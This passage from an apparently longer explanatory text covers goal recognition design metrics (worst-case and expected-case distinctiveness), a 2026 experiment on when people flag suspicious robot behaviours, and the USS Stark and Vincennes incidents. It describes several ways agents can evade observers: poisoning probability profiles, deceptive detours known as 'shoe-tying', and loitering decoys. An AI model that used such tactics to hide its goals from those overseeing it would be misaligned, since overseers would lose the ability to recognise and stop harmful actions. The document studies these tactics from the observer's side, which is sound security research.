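A single long path is enough to make the wcd high, even if hardly anyone takes it. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, in *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, proposed a less cautious measure in 2017. Expected case distinctiveness, or ecd, is the average length of the ambiguous stretch, with each goal weighted by its probability. When actions have certain results, the calculation from place s is

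E(s) = Σ P(a) × [cost(a) + E(s′)]

where s′ is the place to which action a leads. P(a) is proportional to the total probability of the goals that are still possible and for which a lies on a cheapest route. The count stops when the agent's next action must reveal its goal. The ecd is the value of E at the start. Taking the largest term instead of the average would give the wcd, so the ecd can never be higher.

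Suppose an airport has two wings. The west wing leads to a fuel store and a cargo office, and the east wing leads to two passenger gates. Only 2 per cent of people go west. People in the west wing share a corridor for 10 steps before their routes divide, and people in the east wing share one for 6 steps. The airport can afford one new doorway, which it could put in the west wing, so that routes there divide after 2 steps, or in the east wing, so that they divide after 1 step.

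| Redesign | Shared steps, west | Shared steps, east | wcd | ecd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6.08 |
| Doorway in the west wing | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5.92 |
| Doorway in the east wing | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.18 |

An observer who minimises worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) puts the doorway in the west wing, which makes almost no difference to 98 per cent of people. Minimising expected-case distinctiveness (ecd) instead puts it in the east wing and shortens the average stretch over which a person's goal is ambiguous by about 80 per cent.

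Neither measure takes into account that one destination is a fuel store. If each ambiguous step in the west were more than about 31 times as bad for the observer as one in the east, the west doorway would have the lower expected loss. The wcd observer would then have made the right choice, but only because the longest corridor happened to be the dangerous one. If the corridor lengths were swapped, the same rule would favour the passenger gates.

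Wayllace and colleagues found that the choice of measure can matter even when all goals are equally likely. In one block-stacking problem, removing a single action lowered the ecd from 10.2 to 8.3 but left the wcd at 14.6. They suggest using the ecd to choose between designs with the same wcd, which keeps the limit on the longest path while still improving more common cases.

### Misleading the designer

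The ecd depends on the probability of each goal, and an agent may be able to influence these probabilities. Wayllace and colleagues suggest that user profiles could supply them in some applications. An agent who makes many innocent journeys before the redesign can build up a misleading profile, and a group of agents can distort the probabilities for a whole building.

In the airport example, suppose that 60 per cent of people will go west, but earlier journeys suggest that only 2 per cent will. The observer builds the east doorway, and the average ambiguous stretch is 6.4 steps, compared with 3.6 for the west doorway. The east doorway is the better choice only if fewer than about 38 per cent go west. Someone who creates a false record can also benefit from it for a long time, because a doorway is harder to change than a probability in a computer program.

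A lone attacker may not need to deceive the observer. If people bound for the fuel store are rare, an observer using an accurate ecd will leave the west wing unchanged, and the attacker gets all 10 ambiguous steps. The wcd design would allow at most 6, whatever the agents did earlier to influence the observer's probabilities. But under that design, nearly everyone else's goals stay ambiguous for longer.

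But the wcd depends on the designer's assumptions about which routes agents will consider. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes an agent that leaves the most efficient path to reach the line equidistant from the true and false goals, then follows that line before turning towards its true goal. A wcd calculated for efficient agents sets no limit on how long such an agent can remain ambiguous. The observer would need the version with a detour budget, and would have to guess how large a detour the agent would accept.

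Learning from past behaviour can make that guess more realistic, though not necessarily safer. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) calculates the wcd for a particular model of an inefficient agent. It predicts the agent's path to each goal and counts the initial actions that are the same for every goal. Like GRAIL, this method suits honest agents with predictable habits better than deceivers, who can depart from the predicted path.

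The observer can offer rewards instead of closing routes. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to choose incentives that make different types of agent behave differently when the observer sees only part of what they do. For example, an airport might offer domestic passengers a faster security lane on the left. A deceiver could refuse the offer and stay ambiguous, but would have to wait longer. An honest passenger who missed the sign could also end up in the slower lane, so an observer who treated every refusal as suspicious would raise a false alarm.

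## Human observers: a suspicion experiment and two naval incidents

An airport that redesigns its hall still needs guards to decide whether a particular passenger is dangerous. People making such judgements rarely calculate a posterior probability. In a 2026 study of suspicious behaviour, Masters and colleagues showed people videos of dangerous and harmless agents and recorded when the viewers raised the alarm.

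The researchers wanted to generate examples for training security staff and recognition programs, because few recordings show how people behave before they commit a crime. They treat suspicion as a state of the observer, not a property of the behaviour. Suspicion arises when the observer is unsure of the agent's motive and at least one possible goal is dangerous.

### Three ways to approach a dangerous goal

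The plans use a critical distance from a goal, within which that goal must be the most probable. On the street grid, this distance was 4 blocks.

An agent following an ambiguous plan keeps its dangerous goal about as probable as at least one safe goal for as long as it can. If A were dangerous and B safe, walking eight blocks north would be an ambiguous plan. A loitering agent goes straight to the critical distance, makes random moves there for a fixed number of steps, and then continues to the goal.

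To produce deceptive plans, Masters and colleagues wrote a "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The agent works out the best route to its real goal and follows the first half of it. It then picks a random place that is not a goal, goes directly there, and starts again. An agent 12 blocks from A would walk six blocks towards it and then turn off to a random street corner. Every stretch looks purposeful, but the observer cannot tell what the purpose is. These detours can end at any place that is not a goal, whereas an agent that exaggerates has to head for a false goal the observer already has in mind.

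The detours stop once the agent is within the critical distance of its real goal. The published algorithm checks this only at the end of each detour, so the agent keeps taking detours until a randomly chosen stop happens to be close enough. This can make the plans very long.

Masters and colleagues compared these three behaviours with two simpler ones, an efficient route to a dangerous goal and an efficient route to a safe goal.

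### What the participants saw and did

The researchers recruited 30 people online and showed each of them 15 videos, which gave 430 valid trials. The videos covered three settings, and each participant saw all five behaviours in each. In a warehouse, robots were supposed to push boxes into storage areas but might steal them by pushing them through a doorway. In a hospital, robots could go to a charging point or to an MRI scanner, which would be dangerous for them to touch. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that could form an explosive if they all reached the same destination.

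Participants could press "Suspicious" to notify security, which also made a "Stop" button available. Pressing "Stop" halted the agent, and pressing "Safe" ended the video. Participants could not undo any of these decisions.

| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Stopped | Declared safe | Average steps before the flag | Average steps from danger when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient route to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
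| Deceptive | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 11.6 |
| Ambiguous | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Efficient route to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 6% | 16.2 | 14.7 |

Deception and ambiguity delayed participants in flagging an agent but seldom stopped them. A deceptive agent took almost twice as many steps before being flagged as one that went straight to a dangerous goal, and it was about three steps closer to the danger when flagged than the direct agent was. Some of the delay arises because detours make the agent's route longer, but the behaviours still differed when the researchers measured the delay as a share of the whole plan. The distances varied widely from trial to trial, but the difference was statistically significant when the researchers grouped the deceptive and ambiguous agents together.

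Loitering held participants' attention longest. After flagging a loitering agent, they waited an average of 8.2 actions before stopping it, compared with 4.4 for a deceptive agent and about 2.5 for the other two dangerous behaviours. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could use a loitering decoy to distract an observer while a second agent heads for the real goal.

The researchers conclude that their three generated behaviours were more suspicious than the baselines. Judged by how often participants raised the alarm, they were more suspicious than only the safe baseline. Participants flagged agents that went straight to a dangerous goal most often, so they seem to have reacted mainly to where an agent was going. The experiment also had no harmless agents that loitered or made detours. A robot that wandered past a scanner on its way to a charging point would have been a harder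 test of whether people can avoid false alarms.

### Why participants may have been too suspicious

The instructions encouraged suspicion by telling participants that the agents knew they might be watched, and that someone might have manipulated some of the robots into stealing boxes or sabotaging the hospital. Four of the five behaviours did lead to a dangerous goal. The researchers describe no penalty for stopping a harmless agent, so participants had little reason not to assume the worst.

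The percentages for harmless agents match 20 flags and 11 stops in 87 trials. With so few trials, the true rate of false flags under the same conditions could plausibly be between 15 and 33 per cent. Participants stopped about half of the harmless agents they had flagged, on average less than one action after the flag, so the agent had almost no chance to show that it was harmless.

Participants flagged harmless agents much more often in the delivery network, where the odds of such a false alarm were about 46 times those in the hospital and 6 times those in the warehouse. These ratios come from few trials and are imprecise. People in preliminary tests had found the deliveries hard to follow, so the researchers had slowed the animation and rewritten the instructions.

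They had also changed which deliveries were dangerous. In an early version, identical chemicals were dangerous when put together, and participants routinely stopped an agent as soon as it picked up two packages of the same type. In the final version, an agent could handle similar packages without giving away its goal. Participants still raised the alarm earlier in this setting than in the others, perhaps because they were quicker to assume danger when they did not understand what they were watching.

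Participants' self-reported willingness to take risks did not predict who would press "Suspicious" or "Stop".

### When one agent in 1,000 is dangerous

In the experiment, about 94 per cent of flags were correct, mostly because four in five agents were dangerous. The table applies the observers' flagging rates, 88.4 per cent for dangerous agents and 23 per cent for harmless ones, to 1,000 hypothetical agents, fewer of them dangerous.

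| Dangerous agents per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 707 | 46 | 94% |
| 100 | 88 | 207 | 30% |
| 10 | 9 | 228 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 230 | 0.4% |

When only one agent in 1,000 is dangerous, observers would raise about 260 false alarms for every correct flag. Waiting until a participant pressed "Stop" would help a little. At the rates in the experiment, out of 1,000 agents, observers would stop about 126 harmless ones and have a 79 per cent chance of stopping the dangerous one, so about 0.6 per cent of stops would be correct. For half of all flags to be correct, observers would have to flag fewer than one harmless agent in 1,100.

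These figures are not enough to decide whether raising the alarm is worthwhile, because that also depends on the loss an alarm causes, as do the thresholds for expected-cost ranking. Acting on every flag would have a lower expected loss than ignoring them all if acting in the one real case prevented more than 260 times the loss caused by a false alarm.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the rates would probably change with the number of dangerous agents. A guard who had watched thousands of harmless people would expect the next one to be harmless too, and so might raise far fewer false alarms than the participants but miss more dangerous people. On the other hand, every harmless agent in the experiment took an efficient route. Real visitors get lost, wait for friends and turn back for things they have forgotten, which could cause more false alarms.

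Outside this experiment, observers may also be worse at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. A review published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, screened 7,033 studies and found 11 that tested how well people recognise suspicious behaviour. Accuracy was around chance level, and experienced camera operators did no better than novices. If observers performed at chance level and one person in 1,000 were dangerous, only 0.1 per cent of the people they flagged would be dangerous. The review also found signs that familiarity with an area and training in reading behaviour might help.

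The participants in the experiment had an easier task than the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s. They knew where the dangerous goals were, could see every move, and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### Two approaching aircraft

During the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi fighter that was about to attack. Fourteen months later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. The U.S. Navy (2018) released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation of the first incident. The U.S. Department of Defense (1988) published Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation of the second, with comments by his superiors, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*.

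| | USS Stark, 17 May 1987 | USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew could see | An Iraqi fighter flying a pattern used for attacks on ships, which then turned towards the frigate | An aircraft from a joint military and civilian airfield, flying towards the cruiser and not answering radio calls |
| Intentions that fitted | Flying past, attacking another ship, or attacking Stark by mistake or on purpose | Carrying passengers on a scheduled route, or attacking in support of Iranian gunboats |
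| What the crew assumed | The fighter would pass harmlessly | The aircraft was a hostile F-14 fighter |
| Time available | 8 to 11 minutes from radar contact to the first hit, but only 2 minutes from the turn to the first missile launch | About 7 minutes from radar contact to the decision to fire, with the captain aware of the aircraft for about 4 |
| Deaths | 37 sailors | 290 people on the airliner |

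Neither aircraft's crew seems to have been trying to deceive the ship they approached. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile. American tracking data placed Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

### USS Stark

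Stark's crew had some reason to expect the fighter to fly past. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. Iraq was practically an ally, and its aircraft flew over American ships every day. A crew that fired at every Iraqi fighter flying an attack pattern would have shot down many that were no threat to it.

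However, briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Sharp's investigation found that the crew did little to prepare for one. The officer directing the ship's response expected the fighter to fly past, and the people on watch prepared to collect data for a routine report. Sharp wrote in his summary that they expected the fighter to come no closer than 11 nautical miles, but in his detailed findings he wrote that a radar operator told the officer it would come within 4.

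At about 21:03, when the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, the operator asked to send it a standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, but nobody in the control room noticed at first. It launched its first missile at about 21:07. The officer noticed the turn within that minute, but the first radio warning didn't go out until about 21:08. The fighter then launched a second missile, and both hit the ship, which never fired a weapon. Besides the 37 deaths, Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, counts 21 wounded.

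The crew had options between ignoring the fighter and shooting it down. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, an Iraqi fighter had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz three days earlier. The Coontz's crew asked the fighter to identify itself and turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft. They loaded a missile onto its launcher and armed the decoys that draw missiles away. The fighter never turned towards the ship.

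These precautions would have had little downside if the fighter was harmless, so they were worth taking even if an attack was unlikely. A radio call could also produce new evidence, much as a test turn did for the pilot in RESC. The U.S. Navy's rules of engagement called for this kind of gradual response, in which commanders follow an unanswered radio call with further warnings.

The investigators blamed more than the crew's assumption about the fighter. Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. In his report, he cited serious failures of command and accused the captain of "laxness". The captain and the officer directing the response later resigned without facing courts-martial.

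Sharp found that the weapons control post was vacant when the fighter began its attack, and that the technician who operated the gun for shooting down missiles had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed on standby throughout. The ship's second-in-command spent about five minutes in the control room before the attack without finding out what was happening. Assuming the worst would have been of limited use to a crew this unprepared, although the belief that the fighter was harmless may help explain why nobody hurried to fill the empty posts.

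### USS Vincennes

After the attack on Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which emphasised that they could respond before someone shot at them. Vincennes arrived the following year. On the morning of 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used.

The crew had several reasons to suspect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to that airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. An Iranian patrol aircraft was also well placed to pass targeting information to an attacker. The new aircraft flew towards the ship and did not reply to repeated warnings.

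Some of the crew's evidence was wrong. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14s and identified the aircraft as an F-14. The signal appeared only briefly and did not come from the airliner. The operator had not adjusted his equipment to follow the moving aircraft, so the equipment may have picked up a military plane on the ground.

The second error came shortly before the captain decided to fire. An operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, but the ship's recordings show that it climbed steadily throughout the flight. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking his own display, which would have shown the altitude rising. The large screens that the captain used did not show altitude.

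A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone already sure that an aircraft is attacking may reject information that does not fit and misperceive the rest. The team also pointed to fatigue and the stress of combat. Scenario fulfillment resembles the confirmation bias in extended goal recognition, where the observer gives little weight to surprising moves.

### How much did the worst-case assumption matter?

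Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the effect of these errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired even without them. The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that as long as it might be hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would an F-14. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

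If Crowe was right, the worst-case assumption mattered more than the misread data. Crist's view implies that an observer who weighed probabilities might also have fired, because a descending F-14 that ignores warnings is much more likely to be attacking than a climbing airliner is. The captain's earlier behaviour gives Crist's view some support, because he was still using evidence to decide at least until the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. He had intended to fire at that range but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

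The aircraft was flying inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker could do both as a disguise. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he says the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. An observer who demands such evidence but treats every harmless sign as a possible disguise leaves the agent very few ways to provide it.

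The remaining tests were weak. Fogarty found that the standard radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling, so the airliner's crew may not have realised they were being addressed. The ship's crew also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have detected this, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to do so. The ship's crew should therefore have expected no reaction from an airliner, although a determined attacker might not have reacted either.

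Past experience could have supported either assumption, depending on which aircraft the crew counted. In the month before the incident, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the airspace controlled from Oman in a single week that July. So although an aircraft that had been challenged was probably military, one chosen at random was probably an airliner.

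Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a less authoritative source than the official report, says the crew of Sides judged it non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If so, the radar data did not have to lead to the conclusion that the Vincennes crew reached. But Sides was about 18 miles away and was not fighting gunboats at the time.

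Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because he believed Iranian forces had started the sea battle and the authorities had let an airliner fly into it. He found no culpable conduct aboard Vincennes. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. The U.S. Department of Defense was judging its own forces. Its investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorders and could not establish what the pilots had heard.

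As with the museum guard, preparing for the most harmful intention and choosing the minimax response could have led to different decisions aboard Vincennes. Suppose that holding fire against a real attacker would have led to 37 deaths aboard Vincennes, as it did aboard Stark, and that firing at an attacker would have caused no deaths that the observer counts. An observer who assumes that the aircraft is attacking will fire. The minimax response is to hold fire, because that would lead to at most 37 deaths, whereas firing at the airliner killed 290 people. An observer who minimises expected deaths will fire only if the probability of attack is above about 0.89.

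A successful attack might have killed far more than 37 people. If it had killed 290, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and the minimax rule would no longer favour either choice. The captain did not have these figures, and his rules of engagement made defending his ship his primary responsibility.
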